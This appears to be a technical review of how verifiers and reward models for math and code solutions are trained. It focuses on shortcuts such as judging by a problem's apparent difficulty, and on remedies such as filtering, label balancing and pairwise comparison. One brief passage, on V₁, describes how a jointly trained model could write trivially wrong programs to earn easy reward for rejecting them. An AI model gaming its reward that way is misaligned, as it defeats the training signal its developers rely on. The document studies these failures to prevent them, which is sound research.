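Tests that remove part of the input come from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. The answer should depend on both sentences. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues trained a model on the hypotheses alone in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018). On six of ten datasets, the model did better than always guessing the most common label. On SNLI, a large dataset for which crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses, it was right 69% of the time, compared with 34% for always guessing.

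The equivalent for verification is to train a judge on the problems without their solutions, which estimates the problem-only accuracy. This measures how much a verifier could gain by guessing, not how much it does guess. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) makes the same distinction. The paper takes examples that a model could label from the hypothesis alone and rewrites the premises so that the right label changes. Models trained on both premise and hypothesis could still use the new premise to override the cue in the hypothesis.

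A baseline's failure is also inconclusive, because a shortcut may depend on both parts of the input. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) describes a dataset in which the premise and the hypothesis each contain a code word, and only the two words together reveal the label. A model that sees both sentences can score perfectly without understanding them, while a model that sees only one does no better than chance. Similarly, a verifier could accept any answer whose size is plausible for the problem, and a judge that sees only the problem or only the solution would miss that cue.

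A model may behave oddly on an incomplete input simply because it never saw one in training, as Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) argue in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*. This makes it harder to tell whether a finished verifier uses the solution by hiding it and checking whether the verdicts stay the same. They instead replace part of the input, for example giving a hypothesis the premise of another example, and count how often the model changes its prediction. On MNLI, another inference dataset, models changed their predictions in only 47% to 82% of cases. Reading comprehension models did so more than 95% of the time, even though their datasets also contained strong cues in one part of the input.

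A solution to a different problem would be a poor replacement, because a verifier can notice the mismatch without checking the solution. Elazar and colleagues note a similar weakness in their own test, which a model can pass by looking for words that the two parts share. A better replacement is a solution to the same problem that has the opposite label, because a verifier that guesses difficulty will give both solutions the same verdict. A verifier that samples its reasoning sometimes changes its verdict on the same solution, so the tester should run it several times on each solution and count only changes beyond that background rate.

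The reverse test keeps the solution and changes how hard the problem looks. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) uses this approach on models that look for the error in an agent's record of its work. It moves a suspected cue and leaves the error in place, so any change in the answer must come from the cue. To test for difficulty guessing, a tester could present a school exercise as an olympiad problem and check whether the verifier becomes more likely to reject a correct solution.

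In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested four reward models that score solutions to mathematics problems. They measured the absolute change in score after deleting the question, the first half of the solution, the second half, or everything except the final answer. Deleting the question generally changed the scores least, and leaving only the final answer changed them most. Replacing the numbers in the question, or attaching a different question, changed the scores more than deleting it.

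The question also mattered little when a reward model chose among 16 solutions by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Average accuracy over four benchmarks was 66.5% with the question, 66.1% with the question deleted, and 64.4% without any selection. Deleting the question lowered accuracy more for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with eight solutions per problem, where one reward model raised accuracy from 24.8% to 35.2% with the question and to 32.2% without it.

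Difficulty guessing alone can hardly explain these results. A verifier that only guessed difficulty could not improve the selection. Its scores should also depend heavily on the question and little on the steps of the solution, but Xu and colleagues found the opposite.

However, these results do not rule out that difficulty contributed to the scores. A solution's length, notation or restated quantities often reveal how hard the problem is, so a reward model could still estimate difficulty without seeing the question. If that estimate shifted the scores of all solutions to a problem equally, it would not affect which one the model chose. The four reward models also score solutions directly, whereas the verifiers described here write out their reasoning.

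Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models rely more on consistency within a solution than on understanding the problem. Their test with altered numbers is weak evidence for this, because a solution that was correct for the original numbers will usually be wrong for the new ones, so a careful checker should change its score. With the wrong question attached, the Llama model's accuracy with selection fell to 24.0%, slightly worse than with no selection. The reward model evidently used the question when it had one, even though it often didn't need it.

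## How the filter works and how Heimdall tested it

The mixed-problem filter keeps a problem in the training set only if the solver produced at least one correct and one wrong solution to it. The filter applies before training, while a within-problem test can detect a verifier that guesses difficulty only after it has been trained. Shi and Jin trained Heimdall with this filter and trained another verifier without it for comparison.

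### The procedure

Shi and Jin went through the following steps:

1. They collected problems with known answers from the website AoPS (Art of Problem Solving) and the official pages of mathematics competitions.
2. The solver, an open reasoning model called DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, wrote 16 solutions to each problem.
3. A rule-based program labelled each solution by its final answer.
4. They cut out the solver's hidden reasoning and kept only the summary that follows it, so that the verifier's prompts stayed short.
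5. They removed every problem with 0 or 16 correct solutions.
6. They trained a reasoning model with PPO on the solutions that remained, with rewards of +1 and −1.

Shi and Jin note that, as a side effect of step 4, some summaries are very brief, with a single sentence leading to the answer. A verifier that receives one of these has almost no reasoning to check and must largely solve the problem itself.

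Heimdall includes step 5 because uniform problems lack contrastive examples, meaning correct and wrong solutions to the same problem. It argues that training on uniform problems tends to lead the verifier to "simply identify the hardness of a problem" instead of finding where the solution goes wrong. On a mixed problem, a verifier that gives every solution the same verdict is wrong at least once. To do better, it has to pick up on a difference between the correct and wrong solutions, though not necessarily the error itself.

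### How much guessing the filter leaves

In the 100-problem example, the filter removes the 30 problems that the solver always gets right and the 20 that it always gets wrong. That leaves 50 problems with 800 solutions, of which 400 are correct. A judge that guesses difficulty now correctly judges 12 of the 16 solutions to each problem, so its accuracy falls from 87.5% to 75% and its average reward from 0.75 to 0.50. Reading the solutions could now raise accuracy by up to 25 percentage points, twice as much as before.

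More generally, suppose a share *u* of the problems is uniform and the guesser's accuracy on the mixed problems is *g*. If every problem has the same number of solutions, then

accuracy of guessing before the filter = *u* + (1 − *u*) × *g*,

and afterwards it is *g*. How much guessing still pays therefore depends on how lopsided the mixed problems are. With 16 solutions to a problem, the guesser's accuracy on it can be anything from 50%, when eight are correct, to 93.75%, when one or fifteen are. A training set in which every problem had fifteen correct solutions would pass through the filter untouched, and a judge could still score 93.75% on it without reading a solution.

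The filter also doesn't lower the accuracy that a beginner's checks need. On the mixed problems in the example, a check must still be right more than 75% of the time before overruling the guess is worthwhile. The filter does increase the share of training on problems where checking can help, from half to all of it in the example.

### Why the number of attempts matters

The filter works from a sample of the solver's attempts, and the sample can mislead. If the solver's true pass rate on a problem is *p*, then *n* independent attempts all succeed with probability *pⁿ* and all fail with probability (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. The problem survives the filter in every other case:

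P(survival) = 1 − *pⁿ* − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*.

The table gives this probability for several pass rates. The formula gives the same result for *p* and 1 − *p*, so a problem the solver gets right 1% of the time has the same probability as one it gets right 99% of the time.

| True pass rate | 6 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 96.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.75 | 82.2% | 99.0% | over 99.9% |
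| 0.90 | 46.9% | 81.5% | 99.9% |
| 0.95 | 26.5% | 56.0% | 96.2% |
| 0.99 | 5.9% | 14.9% | 47.4% |

With Shi and Jin's 16 attempts, a problem with a pass rate of 0.99 survives the filter about 15% of the time. When it does, it has on average 1.08 wrong solutions, so a judge that accepts every solution is right 93% of the time. With 64 attempts, more of these problems would survive, but they would have on average only 1.35 wrong solutions, and the same judge would be right 98% of the time. Sampling more attempts while still requiring just one correct and one wrong solution therefore makes the filter weaker against guessing. Keeping only problems with a pass rate between, say, 0.1 and 0.9 would avoid this.

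Wrong labels can also let uniform problems through the filter. If labelling mistakes were independent and occurred at the 3.1% rate found in *HSRM*, about 40% of problems with 16 correct solutions would appear to have at least one wrong solution. The real figure is probably lower, because the mistakes are likely to cluster on problems whose answers have an awkward format. Problems that get through this way harm training, because the verifier loses reward whenever it rightly accepts a mislabelled solution.

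### What Heimdall achieved

Shi and Jin tested Heimdall on AIME, which has 30 problems per year. During training they tracked its accuracy on AIME 2024 and kept the checkpoint that did best there, so AIME 2025 is the less biased test. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 62.5% to 94.5%. In fewer than 20 training steps, Heimdall overtook OpenAI's o1-mini, which scored 80.9% when simply prompted to judge the same solutions. Later gains came more slowly, as Heimdall's responses grew longer.

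Checking each solution repeatedly raised accuracy further. The solver wrote 64 solutions to each problem, and Heimdall judged each solution 64 times and took the majority verdict. Accuracy levelled off at about 97.5% on AIME 2024 and 96.0% on AIME 2025, where o1-mini scored 75.3%.

All of these figures pool solutions to different problems, so guessing difficulty could account for part of them. Shi and Jin's other numbers give a rough idea of how much. The solver was right 54.2% of the time on AIME 2025, but on six of the 30 problems it was right at most once in 256 attempts. A judge that rejected every solution to those six problems and accepted all others would be right about 74% of the time, nearly as often as o1-mini. A judge that knew the pass rates of all 30 problems would do at least as well.

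Better evidence that Heimdall reads the solutions comes from using it to choose among them. Shi and Jin grouped the solutions to a problem by their final answer and gave each answer *a* the score

*r*(*a*) − *α* × ln(*NM*) / (*Nₐ**M* + 1),

where *r*(*a*) is the average verdict on the solutions that reach *a*, *N* is the number of solutions to the problem, *Nₐ* is how many of them reach *a*, and *M* is the number of verdicts on each solution. The second term penalises answers that few solutions support, and *α* (0.1 in their tests) sets the size of the penalty. Now suppose the verifier only guesses difficulty. Then *r*(*a*) is the same for every answer to a problem, the answer with the most solutions wins, and the method reduces to an ordinary majority vote. On AIME 2025, majority voting levelled off at 70%, or 21 of the 30 problems. With 256 solutions and 64 verdicts on each, selection with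 Heimdall reached 83.3%, or 25 problems. Four problems is a small margin, but no amount of skill at guessing difficulty could have produced it.

Heimdall did less well on some problems. On one with a pass rate of 67%, it misjudged 17 of 64 solutions. A judge that accepted every solution would have misjudged 21. Shi and Jin use this problem to show that a moderately difficult problem can still be hard to verify.

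They also tried Heimdall on solutions from models that had not supplied its training data. Its accuracy was 90.1% on DeepSeek-R1's solutions and 89.9% on Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The Gemini figure is hard to interpret, since Gemini solved most of AIME 2025 and a judge that accepted all its solutions would have scored well too.

The last two tests went beyond competition answers. For the first, Shi and Jin took ten proof problems from national olympiads, leaving out geometry, and had the solver write one proof for each. They changed Heimdall's prompt to ask whether every step was correct, and experts judged both the proofs and Heimdall's verdicts. Heimdall was right on nine of the ten, accepting both sound proofs and rejecting seven of the eight flawed ones. Rejecting every proof would have been right on eight, so the result depends heavily on the two sound proofs.

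In the other test, Heimdall judged 8,192 synthetic problem-solution pairs from the public dataset NuminaMath, eight times each. It found nearly half of them incorrect with high confidence. Shi and Jin checked ten of the pairs that Heimdall had rejected all eight times, and agreed with it on all ten. This supports Heimdall's rejections but doesn't show how many flawed pairs it accepted.

### The run without the filter

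To test whether Heimdall needed the filter, which the results above do not show, Shi and Jin trained another verifier on all the problems, including the uniform ones, and compared its accuracy on AIME 2024 with Heimdall's. The unfiltered verifier fell further behind as training went on. They take this as a sign that the lack of contrastive examples is harmful.

The comparison is fair to the unfiltered verifier in one respect. Shi and Jin did not filter the test problems, so a verifier that had learned to guess difficulty could still score well on problems that the solver nearly always got right or nearly always got wrong. The unfiltered verifier did worse even though guessing difficulty could have helped it on the test.

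But the evidence is thin. The result appears only as a curve, without a final accuracy for the unfiltered run or any mention of repeat runs. The curve also covers only 30 problems, so misjudging every solution to one problem lowers accuracy by 3.3 percentage points.

The curve shows pooled accuracy, so we can't tell from it why the unfiltered verifier did worse. If the verifier had learned to guess difficulty, it should have had trouble telling correct from wrong solutions to the same problem while still separating easy problems from hard ones, whereas a verifier that was just worse overall should have been worse at both. Shi and Jin don't report a within-problem AUROC for each run or results from using the unfiltered verifier to select answers, either of which would have helped to tell these cases apart.

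Removing uniform problems also changes several other things about the training set, any of which might explain the gap. One is the share of mixed problems. If half the problems are uniform, as in the 100-problem example, they fill half of each batch in an unfiltered run. After the same number of steps, the unfiltered verifier has seen only half as many solutions to mixed problems, so it would lag even if it never guessed difficulty. The gap's growth doesn't rule out this explanation, because the gap between two verifiers that start at the same level and improve at different speeds also grows for a while. Shi and Jin don't say how many problems the filter removed, so the size of this effect is unknown.

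Filtering may also have changed the balance of labels. In the example, it lowers the share of correct solutions only from 55% to 50%, because the always-solved and never-solved problems nearly cancel out. But with a strong solver and many easy problems, most solutions in the unfiltered set could be correct, and a verifier can then earn reward by accepting too many solutions.

The filter also removes problems where the reference answer is wrong and the solver is consistently right. All 16 solutions to such a problem get the label 0, as they do when a problem is truly too hard, so keeping it would reward the verifier for rejecting correct work. Removing these problems would improve the training data for any verifier, whether or not it tended to guess.

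An experiment could separate these explanations by comparing two training runs, one on a fixed set of mixed problems and one on the same set plus uniform problems. Both runs would train long enough to use the mixed solutions equally often, and the share of correct labels would be the same in each. Rechecking the labels on the never-solved problems would deal with most of the faulty references. If the run with uniform problems still had a lower within-problem AUROC, Shi and Jin's explanation would have much stronger support.

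### Earlier and later uses of the rule

The rule predates Heimdall, but early verifiers did not use it. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* generated 100 solutions to each training problem and labeled all of them. For *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang and colleagues balanced correct and incorrect solutions across the whole training set, but a verifier could still learn to guess difficulty from such a set.

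The clearest precedent is a reward model. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*, describe how Alibaba's Qwen team trained one on 361,000 English and 257,000 Chinese problems with six responses to each. They discarded every problem whose responses were all correct or all wrong. Their training method left them little choice. If *k* of the six responses are correct, the loss for a problem *x* is

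−1 / (*k*(6 − *k*)) × Σ log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻)),

where *r* is the model's score, σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability, and the sum runs over all *k*(6 − *k*) pairs of a correct response *y*⁺ and a wrong response *y*⁻. When *k* is 0 or 6, there are no pairs to compare.

This loss rules out difficulty guessing more thoroughly than the filter does. Any part of the score that depends only on the problem cancels in the difference, so a model that guesses difficulty gains nothing even on mixed problems. Heimdall's reward is computed for one solution at a time, so a guesser is still rewarded for the 75% of verdicts it gets right in the filtered example. The Qwen team's recipe is therefore a precedent for the rule, but its success is weak evidence of what the rule does for a verifier like Heimdall.

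The Qwen team worried that the filter would leave only overly simple data, so they added responses from other versions of their model and from models of different sizes. This also helped balance correct and wrong responses. But mixing solvers also makes it more useful for a judge to recognise each model's style, since a problem can have both correct and wrong responses because a large model always solves it and a small one never does.

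To train the solver itself, the Qwen team filtered problems more strictly, keeping only those with two to five correct responses out of eight. They wanted problems the solver could learn from, neither beyond its ability nor already mastered. A similar range would suit a verifier for a different reason, because a verifier that guessed difficulty could never score above 75% on such problems.

Later developers have used the rule to train judges that reason in writing, but they generally give other reasons for it. In *JudgeRLVR*, Duo, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge solutions before training it to write them. They collected eight solutions to each problem from each of two models and gave priority to problems with a pass rate other than 0 or 1, because these yield more informative "nearly-correct" errors. Their experiments compare orders of training and measure how well the final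 model solves problems, so they do not test the filter. In *StepWiser*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) removed problems with a pass rate of 0 or 1 to get a suitable level of difficulty.

*Calibrated Reasoning* (Garg, Tekin and colleagues, 2025) took its mathematics problems from a public collection whose creators had already dropped those that a medium-sized model always or never solved. Garg and colleagues then sampled new solutions from Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B may always or never solve a problem that the first model solved only sometimes, and some of the training pairs do contain two wrong solutions. A developer who changes the solver would have to run the filter again.

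Some developers remove only one kind of uniform problem. Chen and colleagues dropped problems on which all the model's answers were wrong, because they thought such problems exceeded its ability and offered little useful supervision, but kept those it always got right. In the 100-problem example, this filter would lower the guesser's accuracy only from 87.5% to 84.4%, before any balancing of labels. In *Critique to Verify*, Yang, Guo and colleagues instead selected only questions and solutions with an accuracy rate below 60%, so that the verifier would focus more on correct answers in the minority. This removes easy problems but does not, by itself, remove those the solver never gets right.

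*V₁* (2026) describes a similar rule for a model that learns to write programs and judge them at the same time. The model judges two programs together, and at least one of them must be correct. Without this condition, the model could write empty or trivially wrong programs and then earn an easy reward for rejecting them. Heimdall's solver could not make the verifier's job easier in this way because the set of solutions was fixed. Pairs of correct programs remain in the training data, so the rule does not exclude problems that the model always solves.

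These later projects used or adapted the rule without publishing a comparison like Shi and Jin's, and nobody seems to have replicated theirs. The direct evidence that the filter improves a reasoning verifier is still the gap between two curves on AIME 2024.

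## Balancing labels and pairing solutions after the filter

A problem with 15 correct solutions out of 16 passes the mixed-problem filter, but a verifier that accepts all 16 is right 94% of the time. Many developers therefore also balance the labels, training the verifier on equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions. Duo and colleagues, for example, list class balancing as a separate step from choosing mixed problems. Developers can balance the training set as a whole or each problem separately, and the two methods have very different effects on difficulty guessing.

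### Balancing overall and within each problem

In the 100-problem example, the filter leaves 800 solutions, of which 400 are correct. Balancing the labels overall would change nothing, but a judge that guesses difficulty still gets 75% of verdicts right. Suppose the developer draws four correct and four wrong solutions from each of the 50 remaining problems. A judge that gives all eight solutions to a problem the same verdict is always right about four of them, so guessing difficulty scores 50%.

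The table compares several ways of preparing the same data. In the versions that are balanced overall, the developer has removed solutions at random from the more common class.

| Training set | Solutions left | Always "correct" | Guessing difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All problems | 1,600 | 55% | 87.5% |
| All problems, balanced overall | 1,440 | 50% | 87.4% |
| Never-solved problems dropped, balanced overall | 800 | 50% | 81.8% |
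| Mixed problems only | 800 | 50% | 75% |
| Mixed problems, balanced within each | 400 | 50% | 50% |

Balancing correct and incorrect solutions across the whole set stops a verifier from benefiting from giving every solution the same verdict, but it does little to stop one that guesses from each problem's difficulty. This is true even after the filter. If half the problems have 15 correct solutions out of 16 and the other half have one, the set is perfectly balanced overall, but a verifier that accepts every solution to the easier problems and rejects every solution to the harder ones is right 94% of the time.

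Balancing correct and wrong solutions within each problem makes both the filter and overall balancing unnecessary. Problems whose solutions are all correct or all wrong can't be balanced, so they are excluded, and if half of each remaining problem's solutions are correct, so are half of the solutions in the whole set. The verifier's expected accuracy on a balanced problem equals the within-problem AUROC of its verdicts, so training rewards exactly what a within-problem test measures. Checking solutions also becomes useful earlier in training. In the example, the verifier's checks only have to be right more than half the time, instead of more than 75% of the time, to be worth following over a guess based on difficulty.

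Goyal and colleagues applied the same idea to questions about images, pairing an image with a similar one for which the same question had a different answer. The model still answered questions about one image at a time, just as a verifier trained on balanced problems judges one solution at a time.

Pairing discards data. A problem with 15 correct solutions and one wrong one keeps only two of the 16, one of each kind. A developer could instead keep all 16 and give the wrong solution fifteen times the weight of a correct one, which has the same effect on average but makes training noisier. Either way, a labelling mistake can do more damage. If the solver was right all 16 times but the answer-matching rule marked one solution wrong, that solution carries half the weight of the problem. Requiring at least three or four solutions of each kind would reduce this risk.

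### What happened when StepWiser's labels were unbalanced

The best evidence for overall balancing comes from StepWiser, a judge that Xiong and colleagues at Meta trained to assess a solution one step at a time. They first taught two solvers to divide their reasoning into chunks that each serve a single purpose, such as setting up an equation. The larger solver, with 7 billion parameters, wrote about seven chunks per solution.

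To label a chunk, they measured how it changed the solver's chances. They had the solver finish the solution 16 times from the end of the chunk and counted how often it reached the right answer. One of their labelling rules marks a chunk correct if

success rate after the chunk / success rate before the chunk > *γ*,

with *γ* set to 0.7 for the larger model. If 12 of 16 attempts succeed before a chunk and 6 of 16 after it, the ratio is 0.5 and the chunk counts as wrong. A simpler rule marks a chunk correct if any of the 16 attempts succeeds, so it would pass this one. The ratio compares the solver's chances on a problem with its own earlier chances on that problem, so its labels should depend less on difficulty than those of the simpler rule.

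The judge reads the problem, the earlier chunks and the new chunk, then writes an analysis and a verdict. Xiong and colleagues trained it with GRPO, using a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise.

Xiong and colleagues had already dropped problems whose 16 solutions were all correct or all wrong, but this did not balance the chunk labels, because a wrong solution can contain several correct chunks before its first mistake. With the smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter solver, the simpler rule marked 70.2% of chunks correct, and the ratio rule marked 56.5% correct at a threshold of 0.8. They therefore removed chunks from the larger class until both classes had the same number.

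They also trained the 7-billion-parameter judge without this step and tested both versions on ProcessBench, a benchmark of solutions in which people have marked the first wrong step. The score is the harmonic mean of a judge's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones. Without balancing, the average score over the benchmark's four parts fell from 60.5 to 47.9. The table shows both accuracies.

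| Part of ProcessBench | Flawed solutions, balanced | Flawed solutions, unbalanced | Sound solutions, balanced | Sound solutions, unbalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.5% | 42.5% | 80.0% | 95.5% |
| MATH | 62.6% | 41.6% | 72.6% | 80.2% |
| OlympiadBench | 57.2% | 29.8% | 48.2% | 65.8% |
| Omni-MATH | 49.4% | 29.4% | 50.2% | 49.6% |
| Mean | 58.9% | 35.8% | 62.8% | 72.8% |

The unbalanced judge accepted solutions too readily. It missed far more errors but, on three of the four parts, was more accurate on sound solutions. The harmonic mean penalises a gap between the two accuracies, which accounts for some of its 12.6-point drop. The ordinary mean fell by about half as much, from 60.8% to 54.3%.

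Another version of the judge, which gave its verdict without writing any analysis, also scored 47.9, but because it had lost ability rather than become more lenient. Its accuracy on flawed solutions fell to 39.8% on average, while its accuracy on sound ones stayed about the same, at 61.8%.

Xiong and colleagues report that the unbalanced judge's bias towards "correct" grew during training until training became unstable. The reward rule may explain how a small imbalance can have such a large effect. If 56.5% of labels are "correct", always accepting gives an average reward of 0.565 per verdict, compared with 0.435 for always rejecting. Every batch therefore pushes the judge slightly towards acceptance, and its early checks are too unreliable to counter that push consistently. Once the judge accepts nearly everything, it rarely samples a rejection that could correct this bias.

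It is unclear how small an imbalance is enough to cause this. The 56.5% figure comes from the smaller solver, and Xiong and colleagues give no figure for the 7-billion-parameter model they used to test balancing. That model's lower threshold lets more chunks count as correct, so its labels may have been more lopsided. Removing balancing had a similar effect with the other two labelling rules, though. The score fell from 53.8 to 40.0 with the simpler rule and from 61.9 to 49.4 with the rule that combines the success rate with a measure of progress.

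Both versions of the judge trained only on mixed problems, so the filter evidently does not prevent this kind of collapse. But the comparison provides little evidence about difficulty guessing. Balancing removed the reward for always accepting, but a judge could still have earned more reward by accepting most chunks on easier problems and rejecting more on harder ones.

Balancing can also make a verifier reject too many correct solutions in use. A verifier trained on equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions doesn't learn that most solutions are correct. Suppose it is right 80% of the time on both correct and wrong solutions, and it checks 100 solutions from a solver that is right 95% of the time. It will reject 19 of the 95 correct solutions and 4 of the 5 wrong ones, so most of its rejections are mistakes. Xiong and colleagues suspect a similar mismatch in their results. With the simpler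 rule, their judge was only slightly more accurate than an ordinary classifier on held-out steps, most of which were correct. The mismatch matters less when a verifier chooses among solutions to the same problem, because only their relative scores count.

### Balancing when the model judges its own answers

The balance of labels shifts during training if the solver is learning too. Chen and colleagues point out that most of a model's answers are wrong at first and most are correct later. They therefore put equal numbers of correct and wrong answers in every batch used to train the model to judge answers. They also spread each batch over many problems to stop the model from overfitting to a few.

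This recipe drops only never-solved problems, so a verifier that guesses from difficulty would still score 81.8% in the 100-problem example. Spreading the batch over many problems does not prevent this, because most of the correct answers will come from easy problems and most of the wrong ones from hard problems.

The models' gains in judging accuracy don't show how much they guessed, because the figures combine results from different problems. Chen and colleagues also did not train a version without balancing, so the effect of balancing is unknown.

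A voting test gives some evidence that the smallest model learned more than difficulty. The model solved each problem several times and judged its own solutions, and Chen and colleagues combined the judgements with a majority vote. Accuracy rose from 55.2% to 56.4% on the benchmark MATH500. On OlympiadBench it rose from 22.4% before any training to 27.2% after it, while the vote alone reached 25.8% with the trained model. It did not change on Minerva, a set of science problems, and on AIME 2025 it rose from one problem to two (3.3% to 6.7%). Guessing difficulty cannot change which answer wins a vote, so the judgements must have distinguished between answers to the same problem, although the gains are small.

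Balancing also fixed the verifier in *Critique to Verify*, which had begun calling every solution false. Yang and colleagues sampled correct and wrong solutions in equal numbers, after which training was fairly stable and the verifier's accuracy rose gradually.

But a verifier can sometimes recover without balancing. In *FABSVer*, Pan, Bao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write a solution and a verdict on it in a single response. Early in training, the model called nearly all its answers correct, yet the reward for its verdicts kept rising because its answers were improving. When that improvement slowed, accepting everything stopped increasing the reward, and the model began to recognise its own mistakes.

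The reward in this experiment also favoured acceptance. On a correct solution, the verifier earned 1 for the right verdict and 0.5 for the wrong one. On a wrong solution, it earned 0.25 for the right verdict and nothing for the wrong one. The right verdict therefore added twice as much reward on a correct solution as on a wrong one. Under this rule, always answering "correct" earns more than always answering "incorrect" when more than a third of the solutions are correct. A developer who balances the labels but not the rewards can end up with the same bias.

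It is also hard to tell how far the model recovered. The version with 1.5 billion parameters judged its own answers correctly 79.8% of the time, averaged over five benchmarks. It solved 56.8% of MATH500 and less than a third of each of the others, so a judge that accepted every answer on MATH500 and rejected every answer elsewhere would have averaged about 76%. The 7-billion-parameter version averaged 73.7%, and the best fixed verdict for each benchmark would have averaged about 68%. The benchmark is only a rough guide to a problem's difficulty, so a judge that could also recognise harder problems within a benchmark would have come closer to the model's accuracy.

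### Balanced verdicts as preference learning

*CoVerRL* balances verdicts within each problem and gives a mathematical argument for doing so. Its model has no reference answers, so it writes 32 solutions to a problem and treats the most common answer as correct. It judges up to eight of the solutions that reach that answer, then treats a solution with the least common answer as wrong and judges that solution the same number of times.

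The argument is that this balance turns training on single verdicts into a form of preference learning, in which a model learns from pairs of responses to favour one over the other. Let *p*⁺ be the probability that the verifier accepts the solution labelled correct, and *p*⁻ the probability that it accepts the one labelled wrong. With rewards of 1 and 0, the rewards for each set of verdicts have the standard deviation

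*σ*⁺ = √(*p*⁺(1 − *p*⁺)) and *σ*⁻ = √(*p*⁻(1 − *p*⁻)).

With GRPO's advantages, weighting the two possible verdicts by their probabilities gives an expected update, for both solutions together, proportional to

*σ*⁺∇*z*⁺ − *σ*⁻∇*z*⁻,

where *z* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) is the log-odds that the verifier accepts a solution. *CoVerRL* uses the logarithm of *p* instead, which requires an approximation that is accurate only when *p* is near one half. With log-odds, the result is exact for large groups of verdicts.

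If the two standard deviations are equal, the update becomes *σ*∇(*z*⁺ − *z*⁻), which widens the gap between the correct solution and the wrong one. Direct preference optimization, a common way to train models on pairs of responses, has an update of the same form. Any part of the verifier's log-odds that depends only on the problem adds the same amount to *z*⁺ and *z*⁻. It doesn't affect the gap, so the update doesn't push it up or down. The verifier can widen the gap only by responding to something that differs between the solutions.

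*CoVerRL* gets equal standard deviations by assuming that the verifier is about as good at accepting correct solutions as at rejecting wrong ones. The paper's measurements don't fit this assumption well. During training, its version of Qwen3-1.7B wrongly rejected only about 5% of correct solutions, while the share of wrong solutions it rejected rose from about 22% to nearly 50%. At those rates, *σ*⁺ is about 0.22 and *σ*⁻ is between 0.41 and 0.50, so a wrong solution affects training roughly twice as much as a correct one. However, these rates are for solutions with the most common answer, while the wrong solutions used in training had the least common one. Those may be easier to reject, so the true difference could be smaller.

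The conclusion about difficulty guessing still holds without the assumption. A verifier that only guesses difficulty accepts both solutions with the same probability, so *σ*⁺ and *σ*⁻ are equal however poor its verdicts are, and the part of the update that would strengthen its guess cancels out.

Unequal standard deviations can even help. If the verifier accepts a correct solution 95% of the time and a wrong one 60% of the time, the wrong solution has the larger standard deviation and so more influence on training, which makes the verifier stricter on that problem. *CoVerRL* describes this as an automatic curriculum, because training concentrates on whichever kind of solution the verifier judges less reliably. But the imbalance can hurt if the verifier accepts the wrong solution more often than the correct one. With acceptance rates of 80% for the correct solution and 90% for the wrong one,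 the standard deviations are 0.4 and 0.3, so training pushes the verifier to accept more on a problem where it already accepts too much.

The experiments are less conclusive than the mathematics. *CoVerRL* compares its method with an unbalanced run in which the verifier ended up rejecting almost everything. That run also used PPO, while *CoVerRL* used GRPO, so either the balancing or the switch to GRPO could have prevented the collapse.

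The verifier's accuracy on the model's own answers improved greatly in most tests. For Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 54.0% to 86.5% on MATH500 and from 12.9% to 58.8% on AIME 2024. The AIME figure is still poor, because the trained model solved only 14.6% of those problems, so rejecting every answer would have been right about 85% of the time. The mathematics part of RewardBench, a public test for reward models, is more informative because each item pairs a correct solution with a wrong one to the same problem. Scores there rose from 49.7 to 60.9 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 58.6 to 70.0 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

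### Judging two solutions together

Another way to remove the reward for guessing is to show the judge two solutions to the same problem and ask which is better. Any score that a judge gives to a solution *s* to a problem *x* can be split into two parts:

score(*x*, *s*) = *a*(*x*) + *b*(*x*, *s*).

Here *a*(*x*) is the judge's average score for solutions to that problem, and *b*(*x*, *s*) is how far this solution lies above or below the average. A judge that only guesses difficulty has *b* = 0 for every solution. When it compares two solutions to the same problem, the difference is

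score(*x*, *s*₁) − score(*x*, *s*₂) = *b*(*x*, *s*₁) − *b*(*x*, *s*₂),

and *a*(*x*) has disappeared. If one solution is correct, the other is wrong and their order is random, a difficulty guesser picks the correct one half the time, whatever the pass rate. The Qwen team's reward model relied on the same cancellation.

A judge can choose between two solutions without finding the error, for example by preferring the longer one or the one in a stronger solver's style. Its preference also does not show whether either solution is correct, because a pairwise judge has to pick a winner even when both are wrong. Comparing every pair also takes a lot of compute, since 16 solutions make 120 pairs.

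*V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduces that computation with a tournament. The judge reads two solutions and gives each a score from 1 to 10. A solution's standing is the share of its comparisons that it wins, with clear wins counting for more than narrow ones. The tournament gives every solution a minimum number of comparisons, then uses the rest on pairs with similar standings. With GPT-OSS-20B choosing among 16 programs on a recent set from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, this method reached 76.3%, compared with 72.5% for the same number of random comparisons.

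Comparisons worked better than separate scores even without special training. Singh and colleagues had models choose among 16 of their own solutions using each method. On CodeContests, another set of programming problems, comparisons raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 66.1% to 73.3% and the smaller Qwen3-4B-Instruct's from 39.4% to 46.1%. Comparisons can use more computation than scoring each solution once, but this does not explain the whole advantage, because they also did better with the same number of model calls. With 64 calls in total for writing and judging, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged about 45% on coding benchmarks with comparisons and about 33% with separate scores.

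Singh and colleagues attribute the advantage to calibration rather than difficulty. They argue that a judge has no fixed scale for absolute scores, whereas choosing the better of two solutions is a well-defined task. In one example, only 4 of 16 programs were correct, but the judge gave 12 of the 16 the top score of 10 when it saw them separately. It then chose a program that was too slow for large inputs. Comparing the programs side by side revealed the difference in speed, and the judge picked a correct one.

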